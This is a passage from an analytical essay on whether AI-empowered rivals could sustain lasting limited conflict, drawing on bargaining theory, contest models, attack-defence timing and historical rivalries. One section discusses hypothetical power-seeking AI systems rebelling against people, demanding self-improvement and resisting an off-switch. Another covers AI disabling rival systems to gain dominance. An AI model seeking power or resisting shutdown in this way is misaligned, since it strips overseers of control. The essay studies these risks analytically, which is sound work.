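Powell also gives reasons for doubting the theory. The shift in power has to be very large, and a declining state can offset part of it by spending more on arms. A loan or foreign aid could also help by letting the rising state pay more today. In the example, an extra 40 would be enough, though few lenders could finance a settlement between superpowers.

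Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, analysts could identify a dangerous AI rivalry without being able to say which incident would start a war.

### From one war to constant strife

In the worked example, one war settles everything, so constant strife doesn't follow. Conflict lasts only if the survivors have a reason to fight again.

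New shifts in power can give rivals a reason to fight. Powell (2012), in *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, tries to explain why fighting often persists, why it often ends in a negotiated settlement, and why it sometimes starts again. In his model of a government consolidating its control, factions fight when power is shifting quickly, partly to stop a shift that would hurt them. The model concerns factions within a state, but the same reasoning could apply to AI rivals. If each new generation of AI could put one of them ahead, a settlement may last only until the next generation is close.

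Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show how a long future can discourage peace, even though people who will deal with each other again have reason to behave well. A side that does better today may also do better tomorrow, so settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

For example, two rivals might split 100 a year and each spend 10 of its share on arms, which leaves each with 40. A war would destroy 40 of this year's 100, but the winner would take everything from then on and would no longer need to arm. With even odds, each side would get on average 0.5 × 60 − 10, or 20, this year and 50 in every later year. That is 20 less than under peace this year and 10 more in each later year, so both prefer to fight if they look more than two years ahead and don't mind the gamble.

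Rivals would do better to disarm together, but as McBride and Skaperdas point out in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005), adversaries often can't enforce a long-term contract on arms. In a later laboratory experiment, reported in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), the two economists found that conflict became more likely as the future became more important, as their theory predicts. This is useful evidence about the incentive to fight, though the participants had far less to lose than a government does.

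Powell's 2006 article also describes how a state may be tempted to choose war, even when it has no complaint about the present division, if deterring a rival for ever costs more than trying to eliminate it. Constant strife would require heavy military spending, which would strengthen this temptation as long as leaders thought a war could end the threat.

The calculation above assumes that the winner keeps its advantage. In constant strife, victories don't last because the loser survives and recovers, which makes big wars less attractive. If the advantage lasted only two years, each side would gain just 20 from war, the same amount it would lose by fighting.

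Small attacks could still be worthwhile. Suppose sabotage costs the attacker 5 and gives it a one-year lead worth 10. When the lead runs out, the attacker has the same reason to attack again. The victim could pay it 6 a year to stop, and both might be better off. But if nobody could prove who attacked, the attacker could take the money and attack anyway. This may be the best answer to Fearon's puzzle in the case of constant strife. Rivals could agree not to fight an open war because each would notice if the other broke the agreement, but they could still fail to stop attacks that neither can trace.

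Destruction can eventually make peace believable, because it leaves less to gain by fighting on. But in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, losses may exceed the value of the stakes before that happens, and both sides can end up worse off than when the war began. Automated factories that quickly replace lost machines might delay this exhaustion.

### Distrust that feeds itself

Rivals can also keep fighting because each misjudges what the other wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model two groups that both prefer peace, but each fears that the other may be set on aggression. Occasionally one group mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one and retaliates. The other responds in kind, and the conflict continues after everyone has forgotten how it began.

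In the model, each new generation sees only the other side's latest behaviour towards it. Let m be the chance, before any fighting, that the other group is truly aggressive, and let e be the chance of misreading a peaceful act. After t rounds, the chance that at least one mistake has started a spiral is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. A group that sees hostility therefore puts the chance that the other is truly aggressive at

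m / [m + (1 − m)(1 − (1 − e)ᵗ)].

Suppose m is 10% and e is 5%. Hostility in the first round raises a group's fear from 10% to 69%, because there has been only one chance for a mistake. By the sixth round there have been six chances, and the same hostility raises fear from 10% to just under 30%. If that is low enough for the group to risk a peaceful gesture, and the other group is peaceful too, the spiral usually ends. A later mistake starts another spiral. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, for example, fought a series of civil wars from 1851 until hard-line leaders helped negotiate a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

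Better intelligence can prolong such conflicts. If the groups misread only 1% of peaceful acts and the payoffs stay the same, the first peaceful gesture comes in the 26th round instead of the sixth, because an apparent attack is more convincing evidence of bad intentions when mistakes are rarer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict takes up a substantial share of the time even as the error rate approaches zero, unless the groups' initial fear of each other also becomes very small. If an AI system nearly always identified attackers correctly, its rare mistakes could be very hard to undo.

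Ten years later, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, compared three versions of the problem:

- If both sides can see when one of them has misread an act, peaceful rivals eventually learn to trust each other.
- If each side knows only what it saw itself, and mistakes are rare enough, an early mistake can trap peaceful rivals in permanent conflict.
- If memories are short, conflict comes in cycles.

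The middle case is the closest to constant strife. One country acts peacefully, but its rival misreads the act and responds with hostility. The first country doesn't know about the misreading, so the hostility looks unprovoked and it becomes hostile too. Computers that record every incident could make this more likely by keeping either side from forgetting its grievances, unless both sides had the same record.

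The permanent trap depends partly on the strong assumption that each side cares only about the current round. A real government might accept some risk now to find out whether a peaceful gesture could end decades of conflict. But peace returns in the earlier model only because each group wants peace when the other does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the groups faced a prisoner's dilemma in each round, they would always fight. If the small contests in an AI rivalry are prisoner's dilemmas, rivals could keep attacking even if they understood each other perfectly.

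### When AI systems bargain

Governments and companies may leave some of this bargaining to AI systems. The systems might also bargain for themselves. Goldstein considers this second case, imagining AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. They could fight without a state of their own by rebelling within existing states, as in a civil war.

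Goldstein argues that bargains between people and such AI systems would be unusually fragile. Nobody has fought a war against one before, and an AI's test scores are a poor guide to its chance of winning. People might also be so sure that machines will obey them that they never think of negotiating.

The two sides would also be bargaining over power. An AI system might want the right to improve itself, but even limited improvement would make it stronger in the next negotiation. People might want an off-switch, which would make the AI weaker. Either concession would change which side can enforce the rest of the deal.

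Rivals could also struggle to agree on limits to a war. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on attacking cities. AI systems may have no cities or coastlines. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, in which each side is better off holding back only if the other does too. Without familiar boundaries, each side has less reason to expect the other's restraint.

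His argument is strongest if many AI systems act together as one side. Systems with different owners and goals might bargain with people separately, or against each other. An AI that faithfully represents its owner is more relevant to constant strife among states and companies.

Stefan Torges (2021) examines this case in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause extreme suffering. He argues that getting AI systems to do what their owners want wouldn't prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them. Two obedient systems can still have incompatible goals because their owners do. He also argues that developers can't safely leave the problem to the systems, and are better placed to solve it before more far-sighted systems take over. One reason may be that developers can agree on a fair procedure before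 anyone knows whom it will favour.

Torges sees two main solutions. Developers could design separate systems to be compatible and so avoid damaging conflict, or they could build one system together. He thinks a joint system would be better for the world but that developers have some reason to prefer separate ones. Bitter rivals would probably struggle to arrange either, since they would have to agree on the design before they could benefit from it.

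Researchers in this field worry about a bargaining failure in which rivals race to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the problem in 2019. In Fearon's $100 game, suppose one player irrevocably commits to rejecting anything less than $60. The other does best to accept $40, since war is worth only $30. Each player therefore wants to commit first. If both commit to demanding $60 before either notices the other's commitment, their demands add up to $120 and they fight.

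Fighting becomes more likely as the demands grow. Suppose the players split the money equally if neither commits, and each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. In the one equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits to demanding $60 half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases. If the demand is $69, each commits 95% of the time, and they fight in about 90% of cases. There are also peaceful equilibria in which one player always gives way, but the players would need some way to decide which one.

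AI might make such races faster. A government takes time to bind itself and can usually find an excuse to back down, while a program could commit itself in a moment and then carry out its threat. A designer could reduce the danger by making commitments conditional. For instance, a system could drop its demand if the other side had made a similar one.

### Could AI help rivals settle?

AI could also remove some obstacles to a deal. A trusted system could inspect both sides' weapons and report the likely result of a war without revealing the secrets behind its estimate. It could also keep a shared record of incidents, so that each country would know when the other had misread its actions. In the 2024 comparison, this knowledge determines whether the countries eventually reach peace or stay trapped in conflict permanently.

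Rivals would still have to trust the inspector. Each would worry that the other had tampered with it, and a state whose strength depended on a software flaw that others hadn't discovered might refuse inspection by any machine. Better information also wouldn't have helped the rivals in the worked example, who already knew everything and fought because power was about to shift.

Verification could also help the two sides by letting the riser limit its own growth. If inspectors could confirm that the declining side's chance of winning would fall to 0.4 instead of 0.2, the riser could offer 80 today and 110 later. The declining side would get 190, the same as from war, and the riser would keep 210, which is 20 more than it would get from war. A rising power could therefore gain from a believable cap on its own AI. Goldstein likewise recommends better measurement of AI's abilities and a cap on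 their growth.

Promises about what an AI system's owner will do later are harder to verify. A government could let its rival examine the code of its negotiating system and confirm that the system would carry out an agreement, then replace the system the next day. An AI enforcer that neither side could replace or defy would prevent this, but it would have much of the power of a singleton. Without such an enforcer, the most believable agreements would limit things that inspectors can keep checking, such as large data centres, but the rivals could still attack each other in ways that inspectors can't see.

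## Why no side wins

Rivals who cannot settle fight until one of them wins, so constant strife can last only if nobody gains a decisive advantage. Two kinds of model help show when that might be the case. Economists' models of contests relate what each side spends on fighting to what it gets. A newer model by two philosophers is about whether the leader in AI can finish an attack before anyone else finishes a defence.

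### How far a lead in fighting effort goes

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the formula that economists use most. If two sides have G₁ and G₂ weapons, the first wins with probability

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort affects the outcome. A side with twice as many weapons as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3. Luck matters more when m is low. The formula can also describe how two sides divide something between them.

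Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when anarchy can last indefinitely. By anarchy he meant a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include states, Chicago gangs during Prohibition and male elephant seals. Each participant divides its effort between producing from the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more.

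Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and each participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless scramble in which participants consume resources on the move and don't try to defend them.

*The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model comes at a value of m above one. A simple example shows why a value of one matters. Suppose one rival starts with 20% more resources than the other, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. After each round, they divide all the resources in proportion to fighting effort raised to the power m.

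| Decisiveness | Leader's resources as a multiple of its rival's: at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| m = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| m = 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 3.99 | 107 |

Below one, a lead shrinks by itself. Above one, each victory pays for a bigger victory, much as Qin's conquests did in China.

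AI could raise or lower m. A flaw in widely used software might expose all of a rival's systems at once, so that the side with slightly better hackers wins nearly everything. But cheap drones might let the weaker side hold on for years. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas in 2006, and nobody could have measured m for a war between AGIs.

Hirshleifer treated each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken added the collective action problem, in which each member of a group would prefer to leave the fighting to others, and found the opposite result, that the mixture of fighting and production stays stable even when m is above one, though it becomes easier to upset as m rises. Shirking probably limits how hard a group can press an advantage. An army of machines would have fewer shirkers, so AI might make states act more like Hirshleifer's single decision-makers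 and make the balance between them more fragile.

Papazyan (2026) models players who build up power over several generations and finds that, in large societies, power and resources generally end up with a few players if nothing checks the competition. This is evidence against a lasting balance among dozens of states and companies, but weaker evidence against one between two or three great powers.

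### What equal rivals waste

While a balance lasts, arms can consume a very large share of the rivals' resources. Suppose each of n equal rivals has 100 units of resources and uses F of them for arms. The rest goes into a common pool, and each rival takes a share proportional to its F^m.

One more unit of arms raises a rival's share of the pool by m(n − 1)/(n²F). The pool is n(100 − F), so the gain is m(n − 1)(100 − F)/(nF). The same unit no longer goes into the pool, and this costs the rival 1/n, its share of the missing unit. Gain and cost are equal when

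F = 100m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1)).

The table gives the number of units, out of 100, that each rival spends on arms.

| Rivals | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 33 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| 4 | 23 | 60 | 75 |
| 10 | 47 | 82 | 90 |

All this spending is waste, because each rival ends up with the same share it would have had if nobody had armed. But no rival can safely cut back alone. When two rivals with m = 1 spend 50 each, each gets 50, half of a pool of 100. If one cuts its spending to 25, the pool grows to 125, but that rival's share falls to a third, so it gets only about 42. Growth doesn't solve the problem either. If AI made every rival ten times richer, each would spend ten times as much on arms and waste the same fraction of its wealth, though it would also have ten times as much left to live on.

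Real countries spend far less than this, with military spending at about 2.5% of the world's income. For two equal rivals, the formula gives that figure only if m is about 0.026. A more likely explanation is that most of a country's wealth is out of its rivals' reach. If m is 1 but only 5% of what each side has left after arming can be captured, each spends 2.5 units on arms instead of 50. The exposure of wealth can therefore matter as much as decisiveness. AI might increase exposure by putting more factories, banks and power stations under the control of software that a rival could break into.

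In the model, unequal rivals can end up with equal shares. If one has 100 units, the other has 50 and m is 1, each does best to spend 37.5 on arms. The poorer rival spends three quarters of its resources and the richer one just over a third, and they split what is left equally. Hirshleifer's own version of the point, given on the UCLA Economics memorial page *Jack Hirshleifer*, is that the poorer side generally has reason to put more into fighting, so conflict can make incomes more equal. A determined follower could offset a good deal of a leader's wealth this way, in this example until the leader had more than three times as much.

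The model assumes that nobody is eliminated, since it covers one round and a rival that arms always keeps some share. Rivals can be eliminated if we add Hirshleifer's survival minimum. Suppose each rival needs 45 units to survive. Four rivals with m = 0.5 have only 40 each after arming, so they can't all survive, while three would have 50 each and could. Hausken likewise finds that fewer groups can survive as fighting becomes more decisive. A struggle among many states and companies might therefore shrink to a few before it settled into anything permanent.

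### A race between attack and defence

Contest models usually compare the two sides at one moment, but in AI the leader may have time to act before its rivals are ready. This head start is central to a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on whether to expect one superintelligence or several. They write about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but their reasoning also applies to a state or company that owns such a system.

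The first system able to attack has a motive to disable all its potential rivals at once. Any later system has a motive to build a defence. An attack, in this model, permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. If A is the time the leader needs to attack, D is the time the follower needs to defend itself, and L is how far the follower lags behind, the leader wins when

A < L + D.

The systems' development time drops out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both. The lag gives the leader a large advantage. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 25, the leader wins by five days, even though attacking takes three times as long as defending.

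Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two cases in which all three times are uncertain and follow bell curves. Taking the unit as days:

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

In the second case, the follower is ready after 18 days on average and the leader after 30. The combined uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the leader would need to be exceptionally lucky to make up the 12-day gap.

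They also suggest a rougher method for people who can't put numbers on the times. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so it's enough to guess which of the three is longest. Someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days might give the leader at least a 92% chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that such orderings are quite likely, although they would prefer several powers to one for the sake of human safety.

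### How large today's leads are

The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, which is one indication of how long today's leads are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average after 2023.

With a lag of 165 days, the middle of the first range, and another 60 days for the follower to build its defences, the leader wins if it can mount a permanently disabling attack in under 225 days. That sounds possible against a small company with no government behind it, but against China or the United States the leader would have to neutralise an army, an economy and a nuclear arsenal in about seven months. Whether the leader wins depends almost entirely on how long the attack takes, which nobody can estimate well.

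A country can also lead on benchmarks without leading militarily. Benchmarks usually compare released models, and either side may have a better one that it hasn't released. An army must still buy, test and learn to use whatever a model makes possible, and a country with the second-best model might have more drone factories. That country may also have completed its most important defence, such as submarines with nuclear missiles, long before the race began.

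The formula describes one race, but constant strife would involve many. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives twice a year, and each gives the leader a 1% chance of breaking away. The chance that nobody breaks away in twenty years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the chance per generation is 5%, it falls to 13%. The generations wouldn't be fully independent, since rivals would learn from near misses. But a balance that looks fairly safe in any one year may be unlikely to last for decades.

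### Why a leader might break away

The most worrying possibility is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even faster. A lead of a fixed length would become more valuable as research speeds up.

Suppose the abilities of a leader's AI double every six months, and a follower goes through the same steps six months later. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before (6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84 and so on), the leader is twice as capable at month 6, about nine times at month 24 and about 74 times at month 28.

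No real process could continue like this for long, because the formula requires an infinite number of doublings by month 30. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would stop it first. If the leader hits such a limit at month 24, the follower catches up by month 30, so the leader would have six months to turn a large but shrinking advantage into a permanent one. Whether anyone could do that against a nuclear power depends more on armies and arsenals than on AI research.

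Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Modern economies have grown at roughly steady rates, so an early lead in size doesn't automatically widen. But if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, growth could keep accelerating, and the country that started first could eventually produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone.

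This seriously challenges the idea of a lasting balance, because it needs no surprise attack and gives rivals no obvious moment to respond. But the leader would have to keep its methods to itself for years. Britain industrialised first and for a time produced far more than its rivals, until they bought or copied its machines and caught up. The leader would also have to avoid being attacked during those years by a frightened rival targeting its factories and data centres.

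### Why rivals might keep up

Ideas leak even when companies guard them. Researchers change jobs, firms publish some of their methods, and competitors copy models by distillation. The gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks has already narrowed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect that as more groups try to build AGI, the second to succeed will follow the first more closely.

Espionage could shorten the lead further. If a follower can steal each new model two months after the leader builds it, the follower is never more than two months behind, however fast the leader's research goes. In the accelerating example, this reduces the leader's advantage at month 24 from about nine times to about two and a half times. The follower would still need enough chips to run the stolen models, and a leader that expected to pull far ahead would guard its models much more closely than companies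 do today.

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to expect several powers to survive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival and argues that it would provide no perfect defence against nuclear attack. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a rival with a comparable nuclear arsenal.

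Arithmetic supports his doubts about a disarming strike. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that each launcher would survive or fail independently. An attack on the system that sends launch orders could disable every launcher at once. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine sensors that could find every submarine and a "fog of war machine" that could confuse a government with elaborate deceptions about what was happening. Fearon would presumably reply that defenders can keep some weapons off any network and use several kinds of delivery system. That looks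 right for the next few years, but it's harder to be confident about a world in which superintelligent systems have been designing weapons for twenty years.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish a complete monopoly on power from what they call subnuclear dominance, in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. An AI cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure might give its owner such dominance. Fearon's argument is much weaker in this case, because the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons only by risking its own destruction. The argument also doesn't directly cover companies, or countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. So the likely survivors of a long contest are a handful of nuclear states and whatever they choose to protect.

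### How spending changes the balance between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, at least when both sides invest little. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker gets in. The balance may tilt towards defence as spending rises, an effect that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe analysed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

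For example, suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find the same percentage of them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
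| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Searching harder for software flaws at first makes a defender less safe, and the defender becomes fairly safe only after finding nearly all of them. AI makes searching easier for both sides, so it could bring a bad period for defenders followed by a good one. How long the bad period lasts would depend partly on things like how quickly hospitals replace old computers. New software also brings new flaws, so a country that keeps rewriting its systems may never reach the good period.

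The calculation doesn't apply to every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a land invasion uses the number of troops on each side to calculate how many invaders cross the border. Invaders can get through the gaps a small defending army leaves, but a large army can cover the whole frontier. Biological weapons may be different again, because one engineered disease could threaten everybody and a vaccine has to reach millions of people.

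An advantage for defence gives more protection when decisiveness (m) is low. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest formula in which one side wins more often when both are equally armed. Suppose the defender then wins three times out of four. To get even odds, the attacker needs nine times as many weapons if m is 0.5, three times as many if m is 1, and only 1.7 times as many if m is 2. A strong defence combined with low decisiveness would make conquest extremely hard and attacks less tempting, so the conditions that most reliably prevent victory may also make strife milder.

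### Designs for keeping the balance

Some strategists want to keep any state from breaking away, and they propose very different ways of doing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on sabotage, which in their scheme of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction plays the part that retaliation plays in nuclear deterrence. It could range from secretly corrupting a rival's training runs to bombing its data centres. They believe the threat already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that governments say clearly how they would escalate, build AI facilities far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

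In the timing model, sabotage slows the leader down, which shortens the lag and gives followers time to defend themselves. But it has to be very reliable to deter an attempt at dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 10. If sabotage stops an attempt with probability s, the attempt is still worth making when 100(1 − s) is more than 10, so only sabotage that works over 90% of the time will deter it. If the state also loses 40 as punishment for a failed attempt, the required rate falls to about 64%.

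But a state can only punish an attacker it can identify. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay secret, which makes the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent. A state might therefore struggle to deter both a rival's sabotage and a bid for dominance. The RAND objection that the threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons also applies.

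The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A government can retaliate after nuclear missiles land, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. To do so, it must spot the project in time and decide that it is a bid for dominance rather than an ordinary product. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as a sign of how seriously states take such threats. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that expects its rivals to hesitate in the same way may go ahead with an AI project.

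If deterrence failed, repeated sabotage could still preserve the balance, but the remedy for domination would then itself be a form of constant strife.

Mueller would rather make attacks useless. He divides the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put most weight on protection. They advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They want the country to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whichever course AI takes, and to keep its options open afterwards. They don't aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

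The proposed measures are inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack pointless because they could survive it and strike back. In AI, the equivalents might be spare data centres, independent power supplies and networks that keep working when part of them fails. Such measures lengthen the leader's attack time and shorten the follower's defence time, so the balance depends less on the lag being small.

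Rideout seems more robust than deterrence by sabotage because it doesn't need a government to identify the right target at the right moment, and much of the spending would be useful even if no attack came. But nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon nobody has imagined, and rivals may not believe that a programme to counter AI weapons is purely defensive. Poorer countries and smaller companies may not be able to afford the protection.

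The two designs also conflict. Deterrence by sabotage depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, while Rideout would make them harder to damage. The superpowers faced a similar choice in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. If the United States hardened its AI industry and China did not, China would lose its ability to stop an American bid for dominance, and its leaders might strike before the hardening was finished. If both countries hardened their industries at about the same rate, each would be safer from a crippling attack, but neither could stop the other from building stronger weapons.

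## Whether limited conflict stays limited

Rivals who can neither win nor settle may still end up in a war that destroys them. Constant strife can last only if the fighting stays well short of such a war and never ends in peace. Some past rivals kept up limited conflict for decades. Researchers have studied history and war games played by people and by AI models to learn whether rivals empowered by AI could do the same.

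### Rivalries that last

Political scientists call a long-running hostility between two states an enduring rivalry. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz defined an enduring rivalry as one with at least six militarised disputes over at least twenty years. A militarised dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. India and Pakistan qualify, as do the United States and the Soviet Union.

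Diehl and Goertz counted 1,166 rivalries between 1816 and 1992, most of which faded after a dispute or two. Only 63, or about 5%, became enduring rivalries, but these produced around half of the period's wars between states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, take this as a sign that conflict clusters in particular pairs of states rather than breaking out at random.

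About 59% of the enduring rivalries included at least one full war, compared with about 16% of the briefest ones. The other 41% of enduring rivalries are the best precedent for constant strife, because those rivals threatened each other and skirmished for twenty years or more without a full war. Strife could also continue after some wars, as it has between India and Pakistan, which fought in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999 and are still hostile.

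The figures show that strife can last, but about 19 in 20 rivalries ended sooner, which is a reason to doubt that it will. Great powers are probably more likely than most states to stay rivals, because they have more to quarrel about and can withstand more damage.

Counting military disputes may also miss much of what AI rivals would do to each other, because hacking a power grid or sabotaging a training run involves no troops or ships. William Thompson's 2001 list of "strategic rivalries" avoids this problem by classifying governments as rivals if they saw each other as competitors, threats and enemies, regardless of military action. He found 174 such rivalries since 1816, and the rivals faced each other in about three quarters of the wars.

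Diehl and Goertz found that enduring rivals tend to settle early into a steady level of hostility, which usually lasts until a shock disrupts it, such as a world war, a revolution or a sudden change in the balance of power. Many shocks don't end a rivalry, and some start new ones. But if AI keeps changing the balance of power, rivals empowered by AI may face such shocks far more often than earlier rivals did, which would make it harder to keep hostility steady.

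### Wars between great powers

According to Lynch (2024), in *The Future of Great Power Competition*, three quarters of great-power transitions (changes to which states are strongest) since 1500 involved or ended in a highly destructive war between great powers. The political scientist Graham Allison found the same proportion in *Destined for War* (2017), with war in 12 of his 16 cases.

Even if Allison's sixteen cases were a random sample, the true share of such rivalries that end in war could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. The cases aren't a random sample, and historians disagree about which ones belong on the list. Three of the four peaceful cases date from after 1900, and two of those from after the invention of nuclear weapons, so the older record may overstate the danger now.

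Lynch adds that great powers rarely fight each other directly in the first decades of a rivalry. When they do, leaders have usually misjudged a rival badly. In 1914, Germany's rigid plan required it to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, so waiting seemed dangerous. Britain gave mixed signals about whether it would send a full army to help France. Lynch dates the start of the present rivalry among the United States, China and Russia to around the end of the 2000s. Constant strife would have to continue long after those safer early decades.

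No great powers have fought each other openly since the Korean War. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that trade, democracy and changing attitudes have made war less likely. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether large wars had become rarer, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He concluded in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 could still be due to chance, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could rule that out from the statistics alone.

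Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, was just as doubtful in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against each other relative to their opportunities to do so, and found no long decline before the end of the Cold War. He also found no evidence that wars had become less deadly. Nuclear weapons may still have made a difference, because large wars are so rare that a real improvement could take a century to show up in the data.

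The size of wars matters even more here than their number. Clauset fitted a formula to wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. In it, the share of wars that reach at least x deaths is proportional to x^−0.53. Because 10^−0.53 is about 0.3, roughly three in ten of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths go on to reach 100,000, and roughly three in ten of those reach a million. There is no obvious size at which wars stop growing. The formula doesn't cover sabotage or hacking that kills few people, but if small attacks between rivals led to a real war, the rivals couldn't count on keeping it small.

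### From small wars to large ones

Great powers can also be drawn into a war that begins between other countries, or within one. Kempkey and colleagues describe the danger as a chain of four quantities multiplied together:

great-power wars = smaller conflicts × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those with pressure to escalate × (1 − share that calm down)

The formula comes without numbers, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts, great powers back opposite sides in a fifth of them, and a quarter of those lead to a dangerous confrontation, making three confrontations in all. If diplomats and generals defuse 98% of such confrontations, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.06. If they defuse only 90%, it is 0.3, five times as many. A small loss of skill in handling crises can therefore raise the expected number of great-power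 wars more than a large increase in smaller conflicts.

The number of armed conflicts involving states is also rising. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Uppsala counts any such conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so the total includes both minor insurgencies and the war in Ukraine.

The Cold War is the obvious objection to the whole argument. It produced dozens of proxy wars and no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the risk was high all along and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes only just. They offer several pieces of evidence:

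- Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week.
- In 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating 41% of the time.
- When the US Air Force hurried to put Minuteman missiles on alert at a base in Montana, a single crew had the physical means, though not the authority, to launch them.

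These facts show that the machinery was dangerous, but not how close it came to causing a war. An alarm that officers dismiss within minutes may add almost nothing to the risk. The claim that the danger was well managed is also hard to refute, because it could explain any peaceful period.

The number of Cold War proxy wars does not settle whether limited conflict stays limited. If there had been 40, each with an independent 7% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. The Cold War therefore makes a very high risk per proxy war unlikely, but it does not rule out a risk that would be frightening over many more decades of strife.

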